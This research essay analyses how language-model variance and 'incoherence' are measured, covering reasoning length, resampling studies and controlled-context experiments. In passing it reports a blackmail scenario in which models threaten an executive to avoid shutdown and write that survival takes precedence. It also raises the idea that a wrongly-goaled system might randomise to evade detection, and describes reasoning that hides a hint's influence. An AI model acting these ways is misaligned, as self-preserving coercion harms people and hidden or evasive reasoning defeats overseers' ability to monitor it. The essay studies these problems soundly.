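A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the paper said that the best players of many games will look incoherent by this measure, and that a model with no variance would be largely useless for creative writing. Both remarks weaken another argument from that discussion, that a highly capable system with a wrong goal would usually have no reason to choose at random. Avoiding detection might also give such a system a very good reason to do so.

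Splitting the variance into its parts would not correct the inspector's score. His choices vary from morning to morning even when everything that should matter stays the same. In that sense the variation is noise, but it serves his aim. A fair measure would have to judge his rule for choosing rather than his individual choices. He could state the rule ("I toss a coin"), or the researcher could test for it by changing the situation so that randomness no longer helped him. If the fare dodgers stopped watching and most of them used the southern line, an inspector who was randomising on purpose should start going there every day.

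None of the paper's tasks involves an opponent who can exploit a predictable player, so this doesn't cast doubt on its results. But it would matter if someone applied the measure to negotiation or security work.

### Tests that reject correct code

The tests in SWE-bench can be wrong. For example, a bug report might ask for a function to raise an error when a price is negative, without saying which type of error, while the test accepts only one type. Suppose an agent repairs the function correctly in all 30 runs, using the accepted type in 18 and another reasonable type in 12. The agent therefore fails the test in 40 per cent of runs, even though every repair did what the report asked. Its squared bias is 0.16, its variance is 0.24 and its error-incoherence is 0.60.

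If the agent had picked the other type in every run, the same bad test would have produced only bias. So flawed tests make the variance score less reliable but don't always raise it. They add variance only when correct solutions differ between runs in a way the test checks.

Hägele and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of the SWE-bench benchmark. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of this set, which the news site The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The auditors examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them, about 82 tasks or one in six of the whole set, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

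The proportion is probably lower among the tasks that the auditors did not examine, because they chose to examine tasks with many failures. But those tasks also count most towards a model's error-incoherence, which weights each task by its error. The audit does not show how often flawed tests turned consistent work into variance. To find out, someone would have to regrade the code from the failed runs on those 82 or so tasks by hand and recalculate the score.

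### Erratic runs that end in the usual place

Error-incoherence can also be low when an agent behaves erratically. Suppose the coding agent starts on the tax function, switches to the currency code without having learned anything, deletes half of that work, goes back to the tax function, and then stumbles on the out-of-date exchange rate. If its code then passes every test, the run adds nothing to the error or the variance. If every run is this chaotic but fails the same test, all of the error is bias and the agent scores 0, the same as an agent that worked methodically and made the same mistake each time.

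On multiple-choice questions, too, the variance score doesn't measure inconsistency within a run. A model's reasoning might switch from B to D and back to B before it settles on A. If it settles on A in every run, or gives the same probabilities in every run, its variance is zero.

In his reply to critics on LessWrong, Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges this limit, saying that the measure is separate from "how self-consistent successful trajectories are". But the hot mess hypothesis is about how agents behave, and most people would call the agent with the half-deleted currency code a hot mess even if its tests passed.

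The measure can also miss arbitrary sensitivity if the researchers never vary what the model is sensitive to. The safety questions keep the same wording in all 30 runs. If the agent that responded to the wording of a rollback request had seen only "Should we roll back?", its variance would have been 0.09 instead of 0.25, and the test would not have shown that the other wording reverses its usual decision.

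## Does longer reasoning make answers noisier, or does it bring in different considerations?

Most of the models in the 2026 experiments write out their reasoning before they answer, often at great length. Hägele and colleagues found that the longer a model reasons, the larger the share of its error that comes from variance. They consider this their most robust finding but did not investigate what causes it. Each extra step of reasoning can introduce either a mistake or a relevant consideration.

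### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

The main results come from Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. These were among the leading models when the researchers did the work in the summer of 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

For each model, the researchers sorted the questions by the average length of the model's reasoning, divided them into equal groups, and calculated each group's error-incoherence. On SWE-bench, they measured length by the number of actions the agent took. Error-incoherence rose with length on all the benchmarks, though more steeply for some models than for others. On SWE-bench, o3-mini started lowest and rose fastest. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of every size had nearly the same error-incoherence at each length, although the larger ones gave more right answers. On the open-ended safety questions, the spread of the answers' embeddings also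 generally grew with length.

Models reason longer about harder questions, and accuracy did fall as length increased. Lower accuracy doesn't obviously explain the rise in the ratio, although a commenter on LessWrong thought the result trivial because anyone makes more mistakes on harder tasks. Those mistakes could have been consistent, since a hard question may have one tempting wrong answer that the model picks every time, and then its errors are all bias. Lower accuracy also reduces the ratio on a two-option question with definite answers.

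The researchers also split each model's runs on the same question at their median length and compared the two halves. On both GPQA and SWE-bench, the longer runs had much higher error-incoherence but were about as accurate as the shorter ones. As with the two models that took the ten-question test, this can happen if the shorter runs consistently miss the same questions while the longer runs miss many questions, but each only occasionally.

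Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, did find a difference in accuracy. They ran each of ten models 16 times per question on competition maths and GPQA, and for most models the shorter runs on a question were more likely to be right. The two results may be compatible. Feng and colleagues left out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, where length can make no difference. Also, with thousands of runs per model, even a weak correlation can be statistically significant.

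The median split doesn't show that length makes a model inconsistent, because the researchers didn't choose which runs would be long. A run may be longer because the model hit a difficulty, and that difficulty, rather than the length, may make the answer unpredictable.

The researchers had more control when they changed the reasoning budget, a setting that tells a model how much to reason. The OpenAI models offer low, medium and high settings, and for Sonnet 4 the researchers used limits from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. Larger budgets made the models more accurate and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. If length by itself made errors inconsistent, larger budgets should have increased error-incoherence. The companies have not published how the setting works, so it may change how a model reasons as well as how much. Hägele and colleagues think the most likely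 explanation is that models with larger budgets are better at going back and correcting mistakes.

They looked for such corrections by counting how often the word "Wait" appears in Qwen3's reasoning, relative to its length. The word's frequency had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA, but on MMLU error-incoherence was higher where the word was more frequent. Counting "Wait" is probably a poor way to measure correction, because models often go back over their work to no effect. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) reports that only a small proportion of these attempts are effective. Feng and colleagues had another model label each passage as making progress or reviewing earlier work, and for most models the runs with more review were less accurate.

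Averaging had a much larger effect than the budget, since the variance of o4-mini's answers fell in inverse proportion to the number averaged. A model with a squared bias of 0.10 and a variance of 0.30 has an error-incoherence of 0.75. Averaging ten answers reduces its variance to 0.03 and its error-incoherence to 0.23. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent acting in the world can seldom average its attempts, because it usually can't undo its actions and start again.

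### Larger models

The evidence on size is less clear. Hägele and colleagues used the number of parameters as a rough stand-in for intelligence. They grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model tested reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on each group. Larger models had lower error-incoherence on the questions with the shortest reasoning. On the questions with the longest reasoning, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the researchers call this trend noisy. Both bias and variance fell as the models grew, but variance fell more slowly than bias on the hardest questions. The pattern on GPQA was similar, and on both benchmarks reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

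Error-incoherence on the hardest questions again tended to rise with model size for Gemma3 and Llama3, except for Llama3 on MMLU. It also rose with size in the synthetic optimiser.

The paper's abstract emphasises that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". A critic on LessWrong called this emphasis selective, because in most experiments coherence stayed the same or improved with size. With Gemma3, for example, it improved in four of the five groups of questions and got slightly worse only in the hardest. A co-author replied that the overall trend depends on how much weight each experiment gets. In his count of three kinds of evidence, incoherence clearly rises with size in the survey and the synthetic optimiser, while the results for language models are mixed.

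That count gives a lot of weight to the two weaker kinds of evidence. The survey's raters did not judge errors, and in the optimiser experiment even a perfect copy of the program might have a high score. The remaining evidence comes from the language models, whose errors became more consistent on easy questions as the models got larger, but not on hard ones. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent", which seems right.

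### Accumulated slips or different considerations

Hägele and colleagues suggest that variance builds up over a long run unless something corrects it. For example, a model with a 1 per cent chance of making a mistake at each step has about a 90 per cent chance of finishing ten steps without one, but about a 37 per cent chance of finishing a hundred. The mistakes happen at different steps in different runs, so they can lead to different wrong answers.

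But runs might also differ because different considerations come up in them. A doctor thinking about a patient's rash on her way to work might remember that he has just been abroad, and suspect an infection. Or she might remember that he has changed his medicine, and suspect an allergy. Either conclusion would be sensible given what she had remembered, and a longer journey would give her more time to remember such facts.

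If two runs give different answers to a GPQA question, at least one is wrong, whether the cause is noise or different considerations, but the remedy depends on the cause. A model that makes slips needs to check its steps, while a model that responds well to an incomplete set of considerations needs to list more of them before it answers.

Giving every run the same prompt ensures that they all start with the same evidence, but it doesn't show whether their answers differ because of noise or because of different considerations. A model reads its own reasoning as it goes, so two runs soon have different text to work from. Random sampling may have put a false statement in one and a useful fact in the other. All of this variation is noise relative to the prompt, but some of it may be a response to reasons that the model came up with earlier in the run.

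The results on averaging don't settle the question either. As with the three rollback agents, averaging reduces the variance in the same way whatever made the answers differ. The effect of larger budgets also fits both explanations. A model with a larger budget can check more of its steps, but it can also cover more of the relevant considerations, so that its runs have more in common.

### Finding where the answer becomes fixed

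One way to tell the explanations apart is to find where in a run the answer becomes fixed. A researcher cuts the run off after its first sentence, has the model continue from there 100 times, and counts the answers, then repeats this after the second sentence, the third, and so on. If 40 per cent of the continuations end in answer B when she cuts after the twelfth sentence, and 95 per cent when she cuts after the thirteenth, then the thirteenth sentence largely settled the answer. She can read it to see whether it is a mistake, a relevant fact, or something that should make no difference.

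Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did this one token at a time with GPT-3.5, a much older model. At each token, they also tried the most likely alternatives and generated 30 continuations from each. Analysing one answer took about a million tokens, so they studied only 30 questions from each of seven tasks. The likely outcome changed abruptly at least once in 63 per cent of answers on a task of joining the last letters of four names, in 43 per cent on MMLU, and in none on a simple puzzle about coin flips.

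Some of the changes were plainly slips. In one question, the model had to identify an actress born on 19 June 1972. The right answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely until the model wrote "Mia", after which the continuations settled on Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. In a physics question, the model wrote an equation that works out to 8.9, but then wrote 9.8, the familiar figure for gravity on Earth. Other changes happened at tokens that are hardly considerations. In a maths problem about energy use, the likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

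Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the probability that a model would finish an answer without picking a token that greatly changed the likely outcome. The average was between 13 and 33 per cent, depending on the task. Small risks of diversion therefore add up as a model writes, though the estimate includes diversions for good reasons as well as bad ones.

Slips seem to matter less in *Thought Anchors* (2025), in which Bogdan, Macar and colleagues measured how individual sentences in a DeepSeek reasoning model's working affected its answers. They used ten hard maths problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. For each sentence, they compared the answers in 100 continuations that followed it with the answers when the model wrote something with a different meaning in its place. They ignored everything after the point where more than 98 per cent of continuations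 gave the same answer. Sentences that set out a plan or questioned an earlier step changed the answers most. Calculation sentences were the most common kind but had less effect.

One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. A base-16 digit takes up to four binary digits, so the model at first worked towards an answer of 5 × 4 = 20. But 6 is 110 in binary. Each later 6 is written as 0110 to fill four places, while the first 6 needs no leading zero, so the right answer is 19. The chance of a right answer fell over sentences 6 to 12, then jumped at sentence 13, where the model began to convert the number to decimal and from there to binary. The conversion gave 19, which conflicted with 20, and the model eventually identified the error.

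This looks more like the model responding to a consideration than accumulating mistakes. The answer depended mainly on which approach the model took and what it learned by taking it. If random arithmetic mistakes were the main source of variation, the calculations should have mattered most. But the model still seems to have taken its approach by chance, and ten problems, chosen because the model's answers to them varied, can't show how common such cases are.

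### Moving a consideration into another run

If a consideration moved one run towards an answer, it should move other runs the same way. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Thought Branches*, using Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model. They asked it whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job, using eight prompts on which its answer varied. It said yes in 46 per cent of runs on average. They generated 500 runs for each version of a résumé, grouped the sentences by meaning, and measured how the chance of a yes changed after each kind of sentence.

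Similar sentences had similar effects in different runs, so the runs were not just drifting at random. For example, when the model wrote that a candidate's earlier job was more senior, it became more likely to say no. But some considerations had a consistent effect even though they should not have mattered. The model also became more likely to say no after noting that a candidate spoke both English and Spanish, and a second language is no reason to turn down an IT worker.

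Macar and colleagues got a different result when they moved sentences directly from one run to another. They used a fictional office where an AI reads emails showing that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models blackmail him by threatening to expose the affair. The researchers took sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern, from a model's other runs and inserted them into its reasoning. These hardly changed the rate of blackmail. They then had the model continue from the chosen point until it produced a sentence with the required meaning by itself. These sentences had a much larger effect, and some eliminated the blackmail.

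The failure of the borrowed sentences seems to count against the idea that considerations drive the answer, since a good reason in one run should still be good in another. Macar and colleagues think that a borrowed sentence often does not fit what comes before it, so the model ignores it or soon writes something that overrides it. This explanation has some support, because borrowed sentences shifted the plan in the text just around the insertion in 62 per cent of blackmail cases, almost as often as the model's own sentences did (67 per cent). Much of their effect therefore seems to have worn off later.

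The model's own sentences may also have expressed more than the required doubt. "This feels wrong, so I'll write to the board instead" expresses doubt but also states a new plan. A stricter test would use only sentences that express doubt without stating a new plan.

Feng and colleagues removed text from the reasoning instead of adding it. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet map the reasoning in each run and mark the branches that the tested model had abandoned. For all ten models tested, runs with a larger share of abandoned steps were less likely to be right. The researchers then took runs that ended in a wrong answer, cut them off at the end of an abandoned branch, and had the model continue each one eight times. They did the same with the branch removed, and again with a short summary in its place. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer.

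| Model | Which abandoned branch | Branch kept | Branch removed | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | First | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Last | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| GPT-oss-120B | First | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| GPT-oss-120B | Last | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

An abandoned branch of reasoning is usually evidence that an approach does not work. A person who responded well to reasons would not perform worse because of that evidence. Feng and colleagues conclude that the models cannot fully disregard a failed attempt, and that it biases what they write next. If this is right, the models do not always respond sensibly to what comes up in a run.

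However, they edited only runs that had ended in a wrong answer, which probably exaggerates the effect. A football team that lost usually had a better chance of winning at half-time than ten minutes before the end. Similarly, the earlier a researcher cuts a failed run, the better its chances tend to be, even if abandoned branches do no harm in general. Editing a random sample of all runs, including correct ones, would avoid this problem.

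Replacing the failed branch with a summary helped DeepSeek R1 nearly as much as removing it, so the harm seems to come from the length or detail of the failed attempt rather than the knowledge that it failed. For the first abandoned branch in GPT-oss-120B's runs, a summary was little better than the full text. In some of those runs, the model may have been wrong to give up the approach, and the summary would have passed on that mistake.

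### Whether the written reasoning shows what drives the answer

A researcher has to read a decisive sentence and take it more or less at face value to find out whether it is a slip or a good reason. Feng and colleagues assume that written reasoning reflects how the model reaches its answer, and leave testing this to others. Macar and colleagues found two ways written reasoning can mislead.

A model can state a reason that has little effect on what it does. In the blackmail runs, models wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." Deleting such a sentence isn't enough to test its effect, because the model may write the same thing again later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the run, and then compared the outcomes. Statements about survival were the easiest to remove, and the models behaved almost the same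 without them. Sentences that set out the plan had a larger effect. The researchers caution that self-preservation might still influence the models without appearing in the text.

A model's reasoning can also leave out something that affects its answer. Macar and colleagues gave a DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They found 40 questions where the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each, they picked a run that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then deleted the hint from the prompt, kept the first part of the reasoning, and had the model continue 100 times.

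The more of the reasoning the researchers kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had apparently influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to double-check a step. The model wrote "Wait" 30 per cent less often when it had seen a hint. The reasoning clearly affected the answer, since it did so even after the hint was removed. But a reader would see only fairly plausible steps, with no sign of why the model chose them over others.

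The candidates' names had a similar influence in the résumé experiment. Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender when they explain such decisions, but different considerations came up depending on whether the name suggested a Black woman or a white man. On average, these differences accounted for about 78 per cent of the name's effect on the decision. Qwen3-8B could therefore respond consistently to each consideration and still treat candidates differently because of their names.

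When every run has the same prompt, different considerations come up because of sampling, not because of a hint or a name. It is still unclear whether sampling makes long runs less consistent mainly by causing slips or by bringing up different considerations. None of these resampling studies compared long and short runs on the same question, the comparison in which Hägele and colleagues found the clearest difference. A researcher could resample both kinds of run on a GPQA chemistry question and ask chemists to classify the decisive sentences without telling them which runs were long. If false statements decided the long runs more often than the short ones, that would be evidence for slips. If true and relevant facts that other runs had missed decided them more often, much of the extra variance would come from the model responding to reasons.

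## Can controlled changes of context separate response to reasons from noise?

Reading a model's reasoning to find out why it changed its answer is slow, and the reasons it writes down may not be the ones that caused the change. A researcher can avoid both problems by supplying the reasons herself. She includes a fact in some runs, leaves it out of others, and compares what the model does.

### Varying three things separately

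To test the agent that decides whether to roll back a shop's software, the researcher varies a relevant fact (the log shows that payments are failing, or that they are going through), an irrelevant feature (the request reads "Should we roll back?" or "Is a rollback needed?"), and the random seed. She runs all four combinations of log and wording many times with different seeds. If each log always came with its own wording, she couldn't tell whether the agent was responding to the log or to the wording.

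Suppose the agent rolls back in these shares of its runs:

| | "Should we roll back?" | "Is a rollback needed?" |
|---|---|---|
| Payments failing | 90% | 50% |
| Payments going through | 10% | 10% |

Overall it rolls back in 40 per cent of runs, so the pooled variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The researcher can split this into four parts.

- The agent rolls back in 70 per cent of runs with the bad log and 10 per cent with the good one. Each figure is 0.3 from the overall average, so the log contributes 0.3² = 0.09. This is the response to the relevant fact.
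- It rolls back in 50 per cent of runs with one wording and 30 per cent with the other, so the wording contributes 0.1² = 0.01. This is arbitrary sensitivity.
- If the two effects simply added up, the agent would roll back in 80 per cent of runs with the bad log and "Should we roll back?" (40 + 30 + 10). The true figure is 90, and the other three combinations are also 10 points away from what addition predicts. This contributes another 0.01, which statisticians call the interaction.
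- Within the four combinations, the variance averages 0.13. Nothing differs between those runs except the seed, so this is noise.

The interaction is also arbitrary sensitivity, and perhaps the more worrying kind. The agent responds strongly to the failing payments with one wording but only half as much with the other.

The same design can handle an agent that opens the log in only half of its runs. The researcher stops the agent at a chosen point, writes the next tool result herself, and restarts the agent from there with different seeds. What the agent reads at that step then no longer depends on chance.

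The share of variance attributed to each source depends on the experimenter's choices as well as on the agent. Suppose an agent rolls back in 90 per cent of runs with the bad log and 10 per cent of runs with the good one, whatever the wording. If half the runs use the bad log, the log accounts for 64 per cent of the variance. If only one run in ten uses it, the log accounts for 39 per cent, though the agent behaves as before. Two models' percentages are therefore comparable only if both models were tested on the same mix of cases.

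### Estimating the parts from a few runs

In a real experiment, the limited number of runs makes contexts look more different than they are. On GPQA and MMLU, Hägele and colleagues gave each model 10 sets of worked examples and ran it 3 times with each set. Suppose each run produces a probability that option A is right. Even if the choice of examples made no difference, the average probabilities for the 10 sets would differ a little by chance, because each average comes from only 3 runs.

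The standard correction uses two quantities called mean squares. For the between-context mean square, the researcher takes the squared distance of each context's average from the overall average, adds up the 10 results, multiplies by 3 (the runs per context) and divides by 9 (one less than the number of contexts). For the within-context mean square, she adds up the squared distance of every run from its own context's average and divides by 20 (two for each context). Then:

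between-context component = (between-context mean square − within-context mean square) / 3

If the mean squares are 0.57 and 0.09, the component is (0.57 − 0.09)/3 = 0.16. The within-context component is simply 0.09.

The subtraction works because the average of 3 runs still contains a third of the noise variance, here 0.03. The 10 averages have a variance of 0.19, of which 0.16 comes from the examples and 0.03 from chance. This method is conventional. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), which compares scores from different companies' language models, uses mean squares in the same way and notes that, in a balanced design, they give the same estimates as restricted maximum likelihood, a more elaborate technique.

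With so few contexts, the estimate of 0.16 is very uncertain. Its standard error is about 0.09. The examples seem to account for 64 per cent of the variance, but a 95 per cent confidence interval for that share runs from about 29 to 88 per cent. These figures are only a rough guide, because the formulas assume normally distributed values and probabilities are not normally distributed. When the examples have no effect, the estimate is negative about half the time, and researchers usually report negative estimates as zero.

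Adding contexts reduces the standard error more than adding runs. Going from 10 contexts to 30 would reduce it from 0.09 to about 0.05, while going from 3 runs per context to 9 would only reduce it to about 0.08. If each question had its own sets of examples, the average over 100 similar questions would also have about a tenth of the error of a single question. So 10 contexts with 3 runs each can give a fairly precise estimate for a whole benchmark, but only a very rough one for a single question.

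### Counting changed answers

Hägele and colleagues do not report this split. They count the GPQA questions on which a model changed its answer at least once, with separate counts for new seeds, new examples, and both together. They also break the counts down by GPQA's difficulty labels.

The more runs are compared, the harder it is for a model to avoid changing its answer at least once. A model that picks A in 98 per cent of its runs, whatever the examples, has about a 6 per cent chance of changing its answer within 3 runs and about a 45 per cent chance within 30. Someone who saw a higher count for seeds and examples together than for seeds alone might conclude that the examples had made the model less stable, when the only difference was the number of answers compared. The count also doesn't distinguish a model that gives a different answer once in 30 runs from one that changes its answer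 every time.

If the data the researchers have released records which examples each run had, anyone could calculate the mean squares for every question and add up the components. This would show how much of each model's variance on GPQA and MMLU comes from the examples and how much from the seed, and could also show which of the two grows with the length of the reasoning. If it is mainly the seed, long reasoning makes models noisier. If it is mainly the examples, models that reason for longer are more easily swayed by material that should not matter, and developers might reduce the problem by standardising prompts.

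But the split could not reveal any response to reasons, because the researchers never changed a fact that bears on the answer.

The labels on variance components can also mislead. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which tests the stability of models and reasoning strategies, attributes only 0.6 per cent of the variance between models, and 1.2 per cent between strategies, to repeating the run. These figures may understate the effect of chance, because they appear to measure only whether a whole repeat of a benchmark scored higher or lower than the others. If a model gets question 5 right and question 9 wrong in one repeat, and the reverse in the next, its total stays the same. Such changes would count towards the unexplained variance, which is about a quarter of the total.

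### Direction and size

A large response to a relevant fact can be in the wrong direction, and variance doesn't show this because it is calculated from squared distances. Suppose one agent rolled back in 10 per cent of runs when payments were failing and in 90 per cent when they were going through, and another agent did the opposite. The log would account for the same variance in both agents' behaviour.

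CheckList, a method for testing language-processing models, can check whether an answer changes in the expected direction. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted it from software testing in *Beyond Accuracy*. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) summarises its three types of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple examples to check one behaviour. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not change the answer. A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should move the answer in a particular direction. For example, adding "and the soup was cold" to a restaurant review should not make a model rate the review as more positive.

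The last two types compare a pair of answers, so the tester does not need to know the right answer to either question (*Test It Before You Trust It*, 2025). In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' trials, people who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people who did not.

When a model samples its answers, a tester should compare how often it makes each decision over many runs with each wording, rather than compare one pair of runs. Suppose an agent rolls back in 90 per cent of runs under both wordings. If the tester runs it once with each, the two decisions will differ 18 per cent of the time, and the agent will then fail an invariance test even though the wording has no effect on it.

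An agent's behaviour can change in the right direction but by too little or too much. An agent that rolls back in 51 per cent of runs when every payment fails, and in 49 per cent when none does, differs by only two percentage points. Another might roll back because of a single failed payment, though any shop has a few declined cards.

A researcher can test for both faults by raising the share of failing payments in steps, say from one in a thousand to one in two, and watching where the agent starts to roll back. Where it should start depends on what mistakes cost. If a rollback costs £1,000 in lost work and leaving a faulty version running costs £10,000, the agent should roll back once the chance of a fault is above 10 per cent. She can record this threshold before the test and give the agent the same figures.

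### Tests of wording

Most published experiments vary only things that should not matter. *What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Sanvito and colleagues, 2024) proposes two measures for models that sort items into classes. Sensitivity is how much the model's answer for one item changes when the prompt is reworded, and consistency is how similarly the model treats different items of the same class. In the paper's illustration, a model classifies three items of the class "person". Its answers for two of them are stable under every version of the prompt, while its answers for the third vary widely. An engineer can look at what is unusual about that item. Neither measure shows whether the model would respond properly if a fact about the item changed.

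Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, test wording on a much larger scale. They added typos, extra spaces, quotation marks, emotional phrases and paraphrases to well-known benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU. Average performance fell by as much as 21 per cent. Larger and better models were less protected than one might expect. With the most harmful change to spelling or spacing, accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmarks fell by an average of 6.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning), compared with 7.1 to 9.4 for the open models. A single kind of change altered the ranking of six open models in 63 per cent of cases.

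They then split the variance in whether answers were right into two parts. One part comes from some questions being consistently harder for the model than others, and the other from the model answering the same question correctly with one wording and incorrectly with another. The second part made up roughly half of the variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

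These shares are upper limits, as Romanou and colleagues say, because they ran each version of a question only once. Chance differences between runs therefore also count as sensitivity to wording. The problem is probably small for Claude Opus 4.5, which they ran at temperature zero. For a model sampled at a nonzero temperature, three runs of each version would be enough to apply the mean-square correction.

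When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned before answering, its average loss from changes in wording (typos, missing words and extra spaces) fell only slightly, from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

Kunievsky and Evans (2025) ran the published study closest to the three-factor experiment, *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*. They asked five Llama and Gemma models for numerical estimates in areas such as personal finance and transport. For each task they made 12 versions that asked for different things, for example by changing the income in a question about tax. They worded each task in 10 ways, by translating it through a series of other languages and back into English, and collected 25 answers to each prompt, about 1.8 million in total. They split the variance in the answers into a part due to what the user wanted, a part due to the wording, and a remainder.

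In the two smallest models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, what the user wanted accounted for only about 20 per cent of the variance, and most of the rest was unexplained. In the three larger models it accounted for about 50 per cent. So in this experiment the larger models were less noisy and more responsive to a relevant difference, but they were also more sensitive to wording, which was irrelevant. Five models from two families can't establish a general trend, and none of them is recent. But the result shows why the sources of variance need separate scores, since a single score would have combined the larger models' greater responsiveness to what the user wanted with their greater sensitivity to wording.

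Kunievsky and Evans measure consistency and deliberately leave out correctness. A model that estimated a lower tax bill for a higher income would get as much credit for responding to the income as one that estimated a higher bill. For many of their tasks, it would be easy to add a test of whether the estimate changes in the right direction.

### Tests of moral judgement

Moral questions are harder to test because they often have no agreed answer, but researchers have tried changing irrelevant and relevant details there too.

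In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) changed only context that should not matter. They had a model write 1,000 short moral cases, then added irrelevant details, an unrelated emotional story, or somebody else's earlier chat. Eight models listed the morally relevant features of each case with and without the additions. The researchers turned the features into embeddings and measured the similarity of the two lists on a scale where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction.

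The additions often changed how many features a model listed. But the average similarity between lists was 0.80 to 0.86, well above the 0.57 to 0.69 between the same models' lists for unrelated cases. Kilov and colleagues conclude that the models mostly kept track of the same moral content.

That seems a fair reading, but comparing the lists with those for unrelated cases is a weak test. A list could drop one important consideration out of five and still look far more like the original than like a list about something else. A more useful baseline would be the similarity between two lists that a model produced for the same unaltered case. If these also scored about 0.85, the additions would have had almost no effect, and the gap between 0.85 and 1 would be mostly noise. If they scored 0.97, the additions would have mattered a good deal. Kilov and colleagues also warn that a model could pass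 by giving the same generic list for every case, so stability is necessary for moral sensitivity but doesn't prove it.

A directional test would detect the generic list. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, changed details that might matter and averaged over details that should not matter. Each dilemma is a choice about whether to break a moral rule, for example by killing a gang's leader to save hostages. They wrote up to three variations of each dilemma, which spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with the decision-maker's family. They asked every version 10 times in each combination of three question formats and two answer orders, so each figure is based on 60 answers.

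Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found shifts in the same direction, of 12 points for family, 11 for vivid suffering and 8 for benefits. Most models, however, responded most strongly to benefits. A model could disagree with people about the original dilemmas and still respond to changes much as they did. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B agreed with the survey on only 35 per cent of the original dilemmas, but its shifts for vivid suffering correlated with people's at 0.61.

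Averaging over formats, orders and repeats stops them from distorting the shift, but also hides their effects. A model that gives the same answer every time and one that flips with the answer order can have the same average. A researcher with the 60 answers could separate the effect of wording from that of seed and report all three parts.

Two other studies show that the size of a response can mislead. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) counts how often four models reverse their verdict on who is to blame in a personal dispute. Changes meant to push the verdict towards blaming the narrator reversed 10 to 12 per cent of verdicts, while shifting the perspective of the story reversed at least 21 per cent. These figures combine reversals in both directions, and some would happen even if the model read the same story twice. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement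 Matter?*, had 20 models act as jurors in criminal cases and varied the defendant's background and courtroom statement while keeping the case the same. Emotional appeals could harm the defendant, and Wu suggests this is because jurors may take them as a sign of guilt. Anyone who measured only how far the verdicts moved would probably have assumed that the appeals helped the defendant.

### Noise audits

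Organisations can do something similar with people. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) recommend the noise audit, in which many professionals independently judge the same cases. The book divides the differences between their judgments into three kinds. One judge may be harsher than her colleagues in general (level noise). Another may be about average overall but always harder on burglars (stable pattern noise). A third may give a longer sentence because he is having a bad morning (occasion noise). The squares of the three add up to the square of the total, as the parts of a variance do.

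Only occasion noise is noise in the narrow sense, because it is the variation that remains when the judge and the case stay the same. The book uses the word more broadly because it takes the court's point of view. A burglar's sentence should not depend on which judge is free, so a court has reason to worry about all three kinds of noise. But a judge who is always harder on burglars is consistent. She may have a considered view about how much harm burglary does, or she may be harsher because she was once burgled herself. An audit can show that her pattern is stable but not why she has it. To find out, someone would have to change the details of the burglaries and see which changes affect her sentences.

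Occasion noise is hard to measure in people because a judge has to see the same case twice without recognising it. It is much easier to measure in language models, since separate runs share no memory unless somebody provides one.

Comparisons of several models are the nearest equivalent to an audit of several judges. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, models from different companies scored the same set of calls for qualities such as sentiment and integrity. Differences between the calls explained 74 per cent of the variance in the sentiment scores but only 13 per cent for integrity, where most of the variance depended on the model. Each model might still be consistent about integrity, giving a call the same score every time but applying a different definition from the other models.

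*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) extends this kind of design to four factors. It crosses classroom transcripts, scoring-sheet items, models and types of prompt to find out whether errors come from a poor choice of model or prompt, or from biases that all the models share. An audit that checked only for disagreement would miss errors caused by shared biases.

### Who decides what is relevant?

The main objection to all these experiments is that the experimenter decides which differences should matter. In the rollback experiment, the log contributes 0.09 to the variance and the wording 0.01, but these figures would be the same if someone treated the wording as the relevant fact and the log as a distraction. As with the dinner guest and the last apple, we can't tell from the behaviour alone which differences give the agent a reason.

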